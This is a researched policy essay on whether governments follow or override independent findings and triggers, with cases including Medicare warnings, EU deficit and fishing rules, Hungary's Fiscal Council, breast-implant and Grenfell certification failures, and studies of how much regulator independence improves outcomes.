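Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and some disabled people, has a trigger that presidents almost always ignore. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Trigger* (2022) explains how it works. Each year Medicare's trustees estimate whether general tax revenue, rather than payroll taxes and premiums, will cover more than 45% of the programme's spending in the current year or any of the next six. If they project this in two consecutive reports, they issue a funding warning. The President must then send Congress a bill responding to the warning within 15 days of the next budget, and Congress must consider it quickly. But Congress doesn't have to pass the bill, and no cuts follow automatically.

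The trustees issued warnings every year from 2007 to 2013 and again from 2018 to 2026. Of the 15 warnings up to 2025, only the first led to a presidential proposal, a bill that President George W. Bush sent to Congress in 2008. The Democratic leaders who introduced it said the law required them to, according to KFF Health News' *Lawmakers in House, Senate Introduce Bush Administration’s Medicare ‘Trigger’ Bill*. Congress took no action on the bill. The House also waived its fast-track procedure for part of that Congress and all of the next (Congressional Research Service, 2012).

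Presidents have a legal argument for ignoring the warnings. The Constitution requires them to recommend the measures they judge "necessary and expedient", and both the Bush and Obama administrations took this to mean that Congress can't order a president to propose a bill. Critics also doubt that the 45% share is a useful measure of Medicare's finances.

Medicare's trustees aren't an independent body. According to their *2026 Annual Report of the Boards of Trustees* (2026), four of the six seats belong to senior government officials, and the two public seats have been vacant since 2015. Yet the trustees have found excess general revenue funding for ten years in a row. It probably helps that the finding has few consequences for the President. In the 1980s, when a forecast could force real spending cuts, the White House's budget office produced much more convenient numbers.

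The European Union's deficit rules had stronger penalties. Countries that share the euro agreed to keep their budget deficits at or below 3% of GDP, because heavy borrowing by one can harm the others. The European Commission, the EU's executive, assesses each country and recommends what to do, but the Council, made up of national ministers, makes the main decisions.

By 2003 the Council had found that France and Germany had excessive deficits and had given both countries deadlines to correct them. When the deadlines passed, the Commission recommended that the Council find their efforts inadequate and give them formal notice, a step towards fines. The Council's ministers voted on November 25, but the recommendations did not get the required majority. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's. The ministers then adopted conclusions that suspended both procedures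 for as long as the two countries kept new promises to cut their deficits.

The Commission sued, and the European Court of Justice ruled in July 2004. The *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004) explains that a failed vote is not a decision, so the court had nothing to annul on that point. But the court did annul the Council's conclusions, because the Council had suspended the procedures on grounds the rules didn't allow and had changed its earlier recommendations without a new proposal from the Commission.

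The ministers could therefore stop the procedure by failing to agree, but they couldn't replace it with a new one. Daniel Gros, who directed a Brussels think tank, told VOA that the Council still had "the last word" on fines.

The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker* scores EU countries each year on four budget rules, covering deficits, debt, spending growth and the deficit adjusted for the state of the economy. From 1998 to 2021, countries complied in just over half of cases. Those with very high debt complied about a third of the time, and those with low debt about two-thirds. Many failures involved no override, since a recession can push a deficit above 3% without any government decision. The tracker also doesn't account for legal exceptions, and it applies some rules to years before they existed.

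After 2011 the EU tolerated deviations of up to 0.5% of GDP from two of its fiscal rules, and countries that broke those rules tended to exceed the limits by about that much. They seem to have treated the tolerance as the new limit.

In 2012, 22 EU countries agreed to adopt national mechanisms that would automatically trigger corrections when their budgets deviated from their targets. *Enforcement of EU Fiscal Rules* (Larch, Jankovics and Busse) found better compliance in countries with better-designed mechanisms and more efficient governments. But governments that already wanted to control their budgets may also have designed better mechanisms.

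### Redefining the trigger

In 2005 EU governments rewrote the deficit rules to put more weight on the deficit adjusted for the state of the economy. The change was well justified, because the old rule could force a government to cut spending in a recession and make the recession worse. But governments made it only after the two largest economies in the euro area had been caught breaking the old rule. The adjusted deficit also depends on an estimate of how far the economy is from full capacity, which gives whoever decides if a country has complied more room for judgement.

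Germany's pandemic rules show how a government can redefine even a very precise trigger. On March 3, 2021, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the leaders of the 16 states agreed to relax Covid restrictions, with an "emergency brake" that would bring the earlier restrictions back in any state or district where new infections over seven days stayed above 100 per 100,000 people for three days in a row. The national public health institute published the infection figures every day, so telling whether an area had crossed the threshold took little judgement.

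The states still had to write the brake into their own rules. Brandenburg initially set its threshold at 200 instead of 100. North Rhine-Westphalia let districts above 100 keep shops open to customers with a negative test, and Berlin also relied on testing instead of closing shops again. These states changed the agreed response just as it was becoming unpopular, though they could argue that testing made shopping safer. Merkel criticised them on television at the end of March.

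In April the federal parliament took the decision away from the states. Under the new law, restrictions including a night-time curfew began automatically two days after a district had spent three days above 100. Schools had to stop in-person teaching above 165. The law expired at the end of June, and the Constitutional Court upheld its main restrictions in November. Infections began to fall within days of the law taking effect, but vaccination and warmer weather probably contributed, so it is unclear how much the law achieved. The case does show that a legislature can remove a local government's power to override a trigger, at least when a higher level of government is willing to take the blame.

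### Replacing or silencing the decider

Hungary created a Fiscal Council in 2008, after years of large deficits and optimistic budget forecasts. *Independent Fiscal Institutions* (Kopits, 2011) gives its former chair's account of the short-lived council. Parliament unanimously elected its three members to single nine-year terms. The council had its own expert staff and checked whether budgets followed the law, but could not block them. During one budget debate, its staff assessed about 300 proposed amendments in three days and found that the great majority broke a rule against adding to the deficit.

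The council's criticism sometimes worked. When a Socialist government tried to stop reporting the losses of state-owned companies, the council objected and the government backed down. Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party, which won a two-thirds majority in 2010, revived the proposal and passed it.

That November the council criticised the new government's budget. MTI's *Fiscal Council says 2011 budget lacks transparency* (2010) reported that the council couldn't see how the government had reached its main figures and thought the projections for later years far too optimistic, though it still expected the deficit to fall. A Fidesz member of parliament then proposed cutting almost all of the council's funding. By the end of the year parliament had eliminated the council's staff and replaced its members, officially to save money. Kopits isn't a neutral witness, but an outside economist's blog post, Mainly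 Macro's *Uncertain times in Hungary* (2012), also says the government effectively abolished the council.

The council's formal independence gave it little protection, because the parliament that had granted nine-year terms could end them by changing the law. The central bank's governor kept his job after a similar attack because removing him would have broken an EU treaty. An independent body is safer when the government can't change its legal protection alone.

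Hungary's replacement council had more formal power, because the new constitution requires its consent to the budget under a debt rule. But it had no staff of its own, and its members were the central bank governor, the head of the state audit office and a part-time chair whom the country's president appointed. Kopits questioned the first chair's neutrality because of the chair's close ties to Fidesz.

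In 2010, Britain created a similar watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which publishes forecasts and judges whether the government is likely to meet its budget targets. On September 23, 2022, Chancellor Kwasi Kwarteng announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year without publishing an OBR forecast. The OBR had offered to prepare one, but he didn't request it.

Three days later the pound fell to its lowest level ever against the dollar. The government's borrowing costs rose so fast that pension funds had to sell bonds to raise cash, which pushed those costs up further. The Bank of England stepped in to buy bonds. Kwarteng lost his job on October 14. His successor reversed most of the tax cuts, and Prime Minister Liz Truss announced her resignation on October 20.

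The missing forecast was only one of the causes. Investors also disliked the extra borrowing, interest rates were rising around the world, and some pension funds had made themselves vulnerable by borrowing heavily. But without a forecast, investors had no independent estimate of how much the government would need to borrow. A 2024 law requires the OBR to assess major tax and spending plans, except temporary emergency measures, even if the chancellor doesn't ask it to.

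Investors were much less effective at protecting Hungary's council. Kopits shows that Hungary's borrowing costs rose relative to other countries' in 2010 while Britain's fell, though the two countries differed in many other ways. Orbán's government accepted the higher costs and won the next election.

Governments can also retaliate against people who produce unwelcome evidence. On August 1, 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth for July and reduced its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Hours later, President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, claiming without evidence that she had rigged the figures. The bureau routinely revises its estimates as more employers reply to its survey. It also produces figures that serve as triggers, such as the consumer price index, which determines the annual increase in Social Security benefits.

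The bureau continued to report bad news after the dismissal. In September it reported that the country had lost jobs in June, and estimated that employment in March 2025 had been 911,000 lower than previously reported. Trump nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, to replace McEntarfer, but the White House withdrew the nomination at the end of September. Many staff produce the jobs figures using established methods, so a commissioner has little room to change them. Dismissal would be a stronger threat to someone who has to judge whether a risk is "acceptable".

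### Using an escape clause

Some rules specify in advance when a government may set them aside. Since 2011 the EU's budget rules have had an escape clause for severe economic downturns. EU finance ministers agreed to use it in March 2020, when governments were closing businesses to slow the spread of Covid. Enforcing the normal limits would have forced some governments to cut spending while millions of people were losing their incomes.

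The clause stayed in force until the end of 2023, although the EU's economy had returned to its pre-pandemic size around the end of 2021. The Commission cited the war in Ukraine and high energy prices to justify the later extensions. These were serious problems, but an emergency clause can last a long time if new causes can justify extending it. Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises surveillance vacuum in transition phase* reports that after the clause ended, the Commission relaxed its supervision in 2024 as the EU moved to new rules, even though the old ones still applied.

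Under the new rules, ministers may use the clause for only a year at a time, though they can renew it. A separate clause lets individual countries exceed their spending limits in exceptional circumstances. In July 2025 ministers activated it for 15 countries that wanted to spend more on defence, letting each exceed its limit by up to 1.5% of GDP a year until 2028. Russia's invasion of Ukraine was exceptional, but the need for larger armies may last well beyond 2028. If that need proves permanent, governments will have to adopt a new rule or find savings elsewhere.

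### Catch limits in Europe and the United States

In fisheries, independent advice can be compared with many government decisions. Each year the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body, advises on how much of each fish stock boats can safely catch. EU ministers then set legal catch limits, called quotas.

In *Landing the blame*, Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues (2016) compared about 1,500 EU quota decisions from 2001 to 2015 with the advice. Ministers set quotas 20% above the advice on average, but the excess fell from 33% in 2001 to 7% in 2015. About seven in ten quotas exceeded the advice throughout the period, so the decline came from smaller excesses. The calculation treats any quota below the advice as equal to it, so a low quota for one stock doesn't offset a high one for another.

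Regularly allowing catches slightly above scientific advice can deplete a fish stock. Suppose a stock grows by 20% a year and scientists advise boats to catch exactly that growth. If ministers always allow a fifth more than the advice, boats catch 24% of the stock and it shrinks by 4% a year. After 15 years, 54% is left. Ministers can still be reluctant to cut catches, because fishing crews lose income at once while any benefit comes later and partly goes to other countries. Carpenter and colleagues quote John Gummer, a former British fisheries minister, as saying the arguments were "not about conservation, unless of course you are arguing about another country".

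Ministers now follow the advice more closely. *Taking stock 2024* (2024), by the environmental law group ClientEarth, found that they followed it for 80% of that year's quotas for fully assessed stocks. The figure was 94% for stocks that the EU managed alone and 73% for those it shared with Britain. Ministers followed the advice less often for stocks on which scientists had less data.

Fish stocks have also improved. According to the European Commission's *Sustainable fishing in the EU* (2026), boats were overfishing 67.5% of assessed stocks in EU waters of the North-East Atlantic in 2003, but only 31% in 2024. The total mass of adult fish rose by about 37% between 2003 and 2022. Quotas, better monitoring and limits on fishing effort all contributed. In the Baltic, quotas had exceeded scientific advice by less than in western waters, yet stocks didn't recover significantly. The Commission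 blames poor environmental conditions, which made the fish less able to withstand fishing.

Governments around the North-East Atlantic have overridden scientific advice on mackerel catches. They couldn't agree on how to share the fish, so each set its own quota. The Marine Stewardship Council's *Mackerel supplies under threat as new scientific advice recommends 77% cut* reports that total catches exceeded the advice by an average of 39% over 15 years. The stock fell below a critical level, and scientists recommended cutting catches by 77% in 2026. ClientEarth's *Unsustainable EU and UK fishing limits fail to bring struggling fish stocks* (2025) reports that negotiators again set limits above the advice for several struggling stocks.

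In 2006 the United States made scientific advice on catch limits binding. Regional councils, whose members include state officials and people from the fishing industry, propose the limits but may not exceed the level their scientific committee recommends. The new limits took effect in 2010 and 2011. The federal fisheries agency reported that boats were overfishing 17% of the stocks it could assess in 2007 and 6% in 2023. The share of stocks that had become too small fell from 24% to 18%.

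The US record looks better, but the binding advice explains only part of the difference. Many US stocks stay within one country's waters, so the government doesn't have to negotiate over them with its neighbours. Since 1996, US law has also generally required councils to rebuild depleted stocks within ten years. Europe also started from a much worse position, and it cut overfishing substantially while its ministers could still exceed the advice.

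Governments sometimes override even binding advice. In 2017 the US Commerce Department extended the private anglers' season for red snapper in the Gulf of Mexico from 3 days to 42. It left the scientific catch limit in place but admitted that anglers would substantially exceed their share of it and that the stock might take longer to recover.

### When is an override justified?

No one who writes a trigger can foresee every situation, so the required action would sometimes do more harm than good even when the independent body has correctly found that the trigger was met. A power to override can help in those cases, but only if governments don't use it too often.

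Suppose an independent body correctly finds a trigger met 20 times, and that acting would be a mistake in two of those cases. Each mistaken action does 30 units of harm, and each wrongful failure to act does 10. If the government must act on every finding, the two mistakes do 60 units of harm. If it can override findings, it can avoid both mistakes, but it does 10 units of harm each time it wrongly overrides one of the other 18. The power to override is worth having only if the government misuses it fewer than six times.

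Three tests help distinguish a justified override from an evasion: whether the government published its reasons, whether the override ends on a set date, and whether elected representatives voted for it.

| Override | Published reasons | Time limit | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidents ignoring Medicare warnings | A constitutional objection, but no case that action was unnecessary | None | None |
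| EU deficit procedures, 2003 | Yes, based on new promises | While the promises held | By ministers, including France and Germany on each other's cases |
| Hungary's Fiscal Council, 2010 | To save money | None | By parliament |
| Dismissal of the US labour statistics chief, 2025 | An accusation without evidence | None | None |
| EU escape clause, 2020 | Yes, a severe downturn | No fixed date at first | Agreement among ministers |
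| EU fishing quotas above advice | Few, after private talks | Usually a year, but often repeated | By ministers |

Published reasons are useful only if outsiders can check them. For example, Germany's states could have published infection rates among shoppers to show whether testing worked as well as closing shops. If a minister could waive a finding about an AI model, outsiders would likewise need to be able to check the minister's published reasons.

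A time limit works best when the original rule returns automatically, as it did when the House waived its Medicare procedure and the next House didn't renew the waiver. Short limits can still be weak because governments can repeat the exception. EU ministers set fishing quotas above the advice for some stocks year after year.

A vote makes it clear who is responsible, but it doesn't ensure that voters stay informed. Hungary's parliament voted openly to remove a critic, and voters then had less information for judging later budgets. An override should therefore leave the independent body free to repeat its finding, even if the government won't act on it.

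What happens without a vote also matters. After its debt crisis, the EU changed the default for fines on euro countries, so that a fine the Commission recommends takes effect unless a large majority of ministers votes against it. In July 2016, ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to cut their deficits, which made them liable to fines. The Commission then recommended fines of zero, and the ministers let the recommendation stand.

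## Does outside certification weaken a firm's own care for safety?

Even if a government acted on every independent finding, people could end up less safe if the assessed firms stopped looking for dangers themselves. This is known as crowding out, where an outside check replaces some of the care people would otherwise have taken. It could happen in three ways.

Managers may come to treat the certificate as the goal, and so work on what the auditor will examine and neglect the rest.

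Buyers and designers may stop checking safety themselves. A builder who used to ask for fire test results may accept a certificate instead, and a manufacturer whose customers ask no questions has less reason to make a safer product.

The certificate may also shield the firm from liability. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and removes a 10% chance of an accident that would cost the firm $30 million in damages. The precaution saves $3 million on average, so the firm pays for it. If a certificate blocks half the claims, the saving falls to $1.5 million and the firm no longer takes the precaution. US law shields some firms in this way. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over medical devices that have passed the FDA's full approval process. But a year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue a drug company over a warning label that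 the FDA had approved.

### Missing a fault is not crowding out

A certifier can miss a fault even when everyone is as careful as before. Suppose a firm's own checks miss 10% of faults and a certifier misses half of those, so 5% get through. If the firm relaxes and misses 15%, 7.5% get through, which is still fewer than the 10% that would without a certifier. In this example, certification does harm only if the firm comes to miss more than 20%.

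A certifier that misses every problem leaves people no worse off than having no certifier, unless someone takes less care because of the certificate. A disaster at a certified firm is therefore weak evidence that certification made the firm less careful, since the certifier may only have missed the problem.

### PIP's breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) told its certifier that it filled its breast implants with an approved silicone gel, but from October 2002 it also used an unapproved one. AFP's *French court finds German firm liable in implants scandal* (2013) reported that PIP put industrial-grade gel in 75% of its implants and saved millions of euros. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and courts later convicted PIP's managers.

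The certifier was TÜV Rheinland, a German "notified body", which is a private organisation that EU governments authorise to assess products. It approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. According to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, PIP deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its database but did not alter its records of approved gel. Those records showed that PIP bought no approved gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants. Employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming, so a surprise visit would have exposed it.

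The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. But they had to take all necessary steps once evidence suggested that a device might not comply with the rules. The court left the conditions under which patients could claim damages to national law.

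French judges found that TÜV Rheinland had such evidence. In 2021 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence confirmed its liability and admitted claims from 13,456 women (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had breached its duties. But it quashed the award of damages because the appeal court had held the certifier responsible for implants from April 2001, before the fraud began. It sent that question to a court in Lyon.

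In a second ruling the same day, *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the Cour de cassation upheld findings against TÜV Rheinland's French sister company. The company's auditors had played down the problems they found and recommended keeping PIP's certificate, and the company had grown steadily closer to PIP. French courts have continued to take this view of the certifier's duties. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two 2024 rulings that a certifier can be liable for failing to make inspections that the circumstances called for.

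TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) gives the company's side. It says that PIP deceived everyone, that the criminal courts recognised TÜV Rheinland as a victim, and that its role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants.

In the PIP case, the main failure was that the certifier did not detect the fraud. The company cheated to save money, and nothing suggests that it would have been more honest without a certifier. Buyers relied on the certificate, and the Cour de cassation observed that the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, inspires trust even outside Europe. But few surgeons or patients could have tested the gel themselves, so the certificate probably replaced very little checking. To improve detection, the EU now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced audit at least once every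 five years.

### High scores before two outbreaks

In 2008 an auditor from AIB International, an American food inspection company, rated the Peanut Corporation of America's plant in Georgia "superior". Within a year, salmonella from the company's products had made more than 700 people ill, and nine had died. Executives had knowingly shipped contaminated food, and the auditor, as with PIP, failed to detect the fraud. In 2015 a judge sentenced the company's former president to 28 years in prison.

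Crowding out is more plausible among the company's customers. The food manufacturer Kellogg relied on the audits and did not inspect the plant itself. Nestlé, another manufacturer, sent its own inspectors to the company's plants in 2002 and 2006, found poor hygiene, and refused to buy. The audits may have led Kellogg to check less, though it might not have sent inspectors even without them.

In July 2011 an auditor gave the packing shed at Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, 96 points out of 100. Days later, people began to fall ill with listeria from the farm's melons, and the outbreak killed 33 people. The farm had recently installed second-hand equipment that was hard to clean, and it washed the melons without disinfectant. It was not hiding any fraud, and the auditor noted the missing disinfectant but still rated the shed "superior".

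Congressional investigators reported that the farm replaced its old equipment after an auditor raised a concern about it the year before. The owners seem to have depended on auditors to tell them whether the shed was safe, and they later sued the audit company. This looks more like crowding out than the peanut case does, but the owners may have known too little about listeria to do better on their own.

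### Grenfell Tower

In June 2017 a fire killed 72 people in Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London. It spread up the outside of the building through plastic-cored cladding panels that contractors had added during a refurbishment.

The cladding panels on Grenfell Tower had a certificate from the British Board of Agrément, which assesses construction products. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that the manufacturer, Arconic, had concealed tests in which the panels burned far more fiercely when folded into box shapes, as they were on the tower, than when riveted flat. The certificate did not warn of this difference. The inquiry blamed Arconic for dishonesty, but also criticised the Board for lacking rigour and being too willing to accommodate its customers.

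The refurbishment is stronger evidence that certificates can discourage checking. The inquiry found that everyone who chose the materials thought someone else was responsible for the materials' safety. A certificate that appeared to settle whether they were safe made this easier to believe. But the inquiry also found that the architect and contractors did not properly understand the fire regulations, so they might have chosen the same panels without a certificate.

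### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol plane, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod Review, which the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave published in October 2009, concluded that leaking fuel had probably met a hot pipe, and that this danger had been part of the design for decades.

The Ministry of Defence should have found the danger a few years earlier, when it commissioned a safety case, a document setting out the evidence that a system is safe to operate. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified" but presented the job as finished. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, supported the safety case without properly checking it. Haddon-Cave found that those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years,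 so the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

This is the clearest example of people treating the safety case as the goal. Their complacency predated the safety case, which at most made things worse by letting officials believe that someone had searched thoroughly for hazards.

### An experiment on control

We can't know from these disasters how careful the same people would have been without a certificate, but researchers can make that comparison in experiments. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested whether people put in less effort when someone controls them.

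In their game, one player (the agent) had 120 points and chose how many to give to another (the principal), who received double the amount. Before the agent chose, the principal could require a minimum gift or leave the agent free. The minimum was 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game, and each version had between 134 and 144 participants.

With a minimum of 10, agents gave an average of 23 points when the principal left them free to choose and 17.5 when the principal imposed the minimum. For example, suppose half the agents would freely give nothing and half would give 46. The minimum raises the first group's gift to 10, but if it offends the second group and they cut theirs to 25, the average falls from 23 to 17.5. Most agents who gave less said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. With a minimum of 20, the gain from selfish agents roughly cancelled the loss from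 generous ones.

The result has not replicated well. *Hidden Costs of Control* (Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, 2010) repeated the two versions with the lower minimums three times, with 364 students in Germany and Italy. Some agents again gave less when controlled, but the effect was mostly small and rarely outweighed the gain from selfish agents. When the same students answered questions about imaginary jobs, they said that control would reduce their motivation considerably. In a further experiment with 228 participants, whose pay didn't depend on their choices, the harm from control did outweigh the benefit. Managers who say that inspections reduce their staff's motivation may therefore be overstating the effect when money is at stake.

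The original study also gives reason to doubt that the effect applies to certification, because the effect disappeared when the experimenters, rather than the principal, imposed the minimum. A firm has little reason to take a certificate requirement as an insult when the law imposes it on all its competitors too. The experiment also involved students making anonymous gifts, while a company's managers have to consider budgets, customers and shareholders, and much of what they spend on safety isn't generosity in the first place. The experiment may be more relevant to an engineer who takes pride in her work and resents a new checklist. It doesn't test whether buyers stop checking or whether a liability shield makes firms careless.

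### Inspections assigned at random

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) provides the best evidence against a general crowding-out effect. It compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California's safety regulator had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that had been eligible but not chosen.

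Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Both estimates are imprecise, with plausible ranges of 2% to 18% for injuries and 8% to 51% for costs. But if inspections had made employers careless, injuries should have risen. Levine and his colleagues found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

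The same team later studied a federal programme, described in Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, that targeted workplaces with two to four times the average US injury rate. In a 2023 article, the team estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. Similarly, in the pollution experiment in Gujarat, factories became cleaner when their auditors became more accurate.

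These studies make it unlikely that outside checks usually weaken a firm's own care for safety. They are weaker evidence about certificates, because a workplace inspector can order repairs and impose fines but doesn't issue a certificate that the employer can show to customers or a court. The studies also measure common injuries, which remind managers of the danger every year. A firm that has never had a serious accident gets no such reminder and may more easily treat a certificate as proof that it is safe.

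### Keeping the firm responsible

The risk of crowding out is therefore a reason to design certification carefully rather than avoid it. Three features should help, though this is inferred more from how crowding out works than from direct tests.

Most importantly, a certificate should not shield the firm from liability. A court could treat it as some evidence that the firm took care, while still letting victims argue that the firm knew of a danger or should have looked for one. But this gives firms less reason to join a voluntary scheme, so some proposals for licensing AI assessors offer legal protection in return. Making the certifier liable as well gives it a reason to be careful, and gives victims someone to sue if the firm goes bankrupt, as PIP did. In February 2023 a French court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's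 TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

The firm should also name an executive who is personally responsible for safety. After the Nimrod Review, the Ministry of Defence appointed "duty holders", senior people who answer personally for the safety of the aircraft under their control. The firm's executive should have to sign a statement explaining why the product is safe enough to sell, not merely confirming that it has passed an audit. That makes it harder for everyone to assume that safety is someone else's job. But an executive who fears blame may prefer not to investigate, so the law should also require the firm to look for dangers.

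Finally, a certificate should list what the certifier did not test. Surgeons could have read on PIP's certificate that the auditors had checked procedures and records on announced visits but had not analysed the gel. Buyers who need more assurance would then know what to ask for. Some will ignore the list, especially if it is long. A certifier also can't list a weakness that the manufacturer has hidden. The Grenfell inquiry therefore recommended that manufacturers hand over a product's full testing history, and that certificates include all the test results on which they are based.

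## Does independence improve regulatory results?

Random inspections made Californian workplaces safer, but the research showing this compared inspection with no inspection, so it doesn't show whether inspectors do better when they don't take orders from politicians. Researchers have written a great deal about why governments create independent agencies and much less about whether those agencies do a better job.

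Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, point out that independence can improve results only if a whole chain holds:

1. A law granting independence must lead the agency to act independently.
2. Acting independently must lead it to make better decisions.
3. Better decisions must produce better outcomes, such as fewer accidents or lower prices.

Even if every link holds, the total effect may be small. Suppose an increase of one standard deviation at any step raises the next step by 0.3 standard deviations. If the law affects outcomes only through this chain, an increase of one standard deviation in legal independence would improve outcomes by 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027 standard deviations, which few studies could detect.

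### From law to practice

Hanretty and Koop tested the first link on 87 regulators in 17 western European countries. The regulators covered competition, finance, energy, telecoms, medicines, food safety and the environment. Actual independence is hard to observe, so they traced the careers of 321 agency heads to measure how long heads stayed on average and how often a change of government led to a new head within six months. After Greece's 2004 election, for example, every board member of the financial markets regulator lost their job.

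Heads of agencies with more formal independence had more secure jobs, once Hanretty and Koop allowed for other differences between countries. The effect was modest, with one standard deviation more formal independence raising actual independence by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The rule of law, meaning roughly how far a country's politicians and citizens respect the law, had more than twice the effect. To make the Greek regulator as independent as its German counterpart, Greece would have had to give it nearly the strongest legal protection in the sample and also become as law-abiding as Norway.

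Without those adjustments, the correlation between formal and actual independence was only 0.03. We would expect this if countries whose politicians respect the law less tend to write more protection into their statutes. But it also means the result depends on having adjusted for the right things.

Job security is an imperfect measure of independence, because a head who always obeys the government may keep the job for years. Hanretty and Koop looked for such obedience among the 26 heads who had served at least 12 years and found little sign of it. Their measure would also miss a head who is secure in the job but close to the industry.

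The examples also suggest a gap in many laws, because a fixed term gives little protection to an agency head who wants to be reappointed. Governments rarely dismissed one. Far more often, they waited for the term to end and then chose someone else. Portugal's government declined to reappoint the chairman of its competition authority after he had quarrelled with ministers over his tough treatment of former state-owned utilities.

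Gilardi and Maggetti report a smaller study that measured actual independence more directly, from how agencies and politicians behaved. Across 16 regulators, formal independence explained only about 5% of the variation in actual independence from politicians. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's was less independent. With only 16 cases, though, the estimate is consistent with either no effect or a large one. Older agencies tended to be more independent of politicians, perhaps because they had had time to build a reputation and expertise.

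### Who gets the job

Legal protection may also change whom politicians appoint. *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2016) examined about 700 top appointments at more than 100 regulators in 16 western European countries between 1996 and 2013. It counted appointees as partisan if they had ties to a party then in government, for example as a former minister, candidate, adviser or party member.

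The share of appointees who were partisan was 14% in the fifth of agencies with the least formal independence and 35% in the fifth with the most. After adjusting for the agency's size and age, the type of post, the rule of law and other factors, Ennser-Jedenastik estimated that the chance of a partisan appointment rose from 3% at the bottom of the independence scale to between 26% and 28% at the top. Agency heads were much more likely to be partisan than deputies and board members.

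Ennser-Jedenastik's explanation is that politicians who can't give an agency orders try to appoint people who will do what they want without being told. Political favouritism could instead be the reason agencies are made independent, because a country known for it has more need to promise independence. Half of the Austrian appointees were partisan, compared with none in Denmark or Finland. But within the same country, more independent agencies also had more partisan appointees, which differences between countries can't explain.

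This is compatible with what Hanretty and Koop found. A minister who can't easily remove an agency's head has more reason to appoint an ally. That ally may stay on under the next government, since earlier research by Ennser-Jedenastik found that formal independence protects heads with ties to the opposition. Someone with party ties doesn't necessarily follow instructions, and a former minister may know the industry well. Still, a law that protects a decider from interference once in office can lead politicians to interfere more in the appointment.

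### Do independent agencies make better decisions?

The best evidence on the second link comes from competition authorities, which investigate cartels and review mergers. *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (Hanretty and Koop, 2017) uses 315 annual ratings of authorities in 30 mostly rich countries from 2005 to 2014. The ratings, from one to five stars, come from Global Competition Review, a trade publisher. Its editors base them on a survey of the lawyers, economists and others who deal with each authority, along with interviews and data on staff and cases.

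An authority that was average in formal independence and everything else in the model had a 20% chance of receiving at least four stars. Moving its independence into the top fifth raised that to just over 40%. This raised the chance more than adding 100 staff did, even though 100 more staff would have more than doubled the authority's size in half of the observations. Broader legal powers helped about as much as independence.

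Individual authorities varied a great deal around this pattern:

| Authority | Formal independence (higher is more independent) | Stars at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission | 1.52 | 5 |
| German Federal Cartel Office | −1.44 | 5 |
| Mexican Federal Economic Competition Commission | 2.17 | 3 |
| Polish Office of Competition and Consumer Protection | −3.52 | 3 |

The ratings may also favour independent authorities by design. Global Competition Review gives credit for pursuing politically sensitive cases, such as those against former state-owned companies. Pursuing such cases is itself a sign of independence, so part of the result may be true by definition. Many raters are also lawyers who appear before the authorities they rate, and they may value clear reasoning and sophisticated economics more than consumers would. Only about one in seven of the experts the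 publisher identified replied, but their ratings agreed moderately well with a separate survey of business executives, who have different interests.

Hanretty and Koop left out authorities that were part of a ministry, such as the antitrust division of the US Department of Justice. Their result therefore suggests that independent bodies do better work when they have more legal protection, but it doesn't show that they do better than a minister.

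They also expected political accountability to improve an authority's work, because people tend to think more carefully when they know they will have to explain themselves. They scored each authority on duties such as sending its plans, budgets and reports to the government and parliament. Moving an authority's accountability score into the top fifth *lowered* its chance of four stars from 20% to 11.6%. This effect was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis, so it is safer to conclude only that accountability didn't help. Independence also didn't clearly work better when combined with accountability, although it is supposed to.

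Annual plans and reports may take up staff time without making anyone explain a particular decision, or officials who must report to politicians may start to anticipate what those politicians want. Either way, the finding is only weak evidence against leaving decisions to elected officials. It concerns paperwork that independent bodies send to politicians, whereas people who favor that approach care most about whether voters can remove those in charge.

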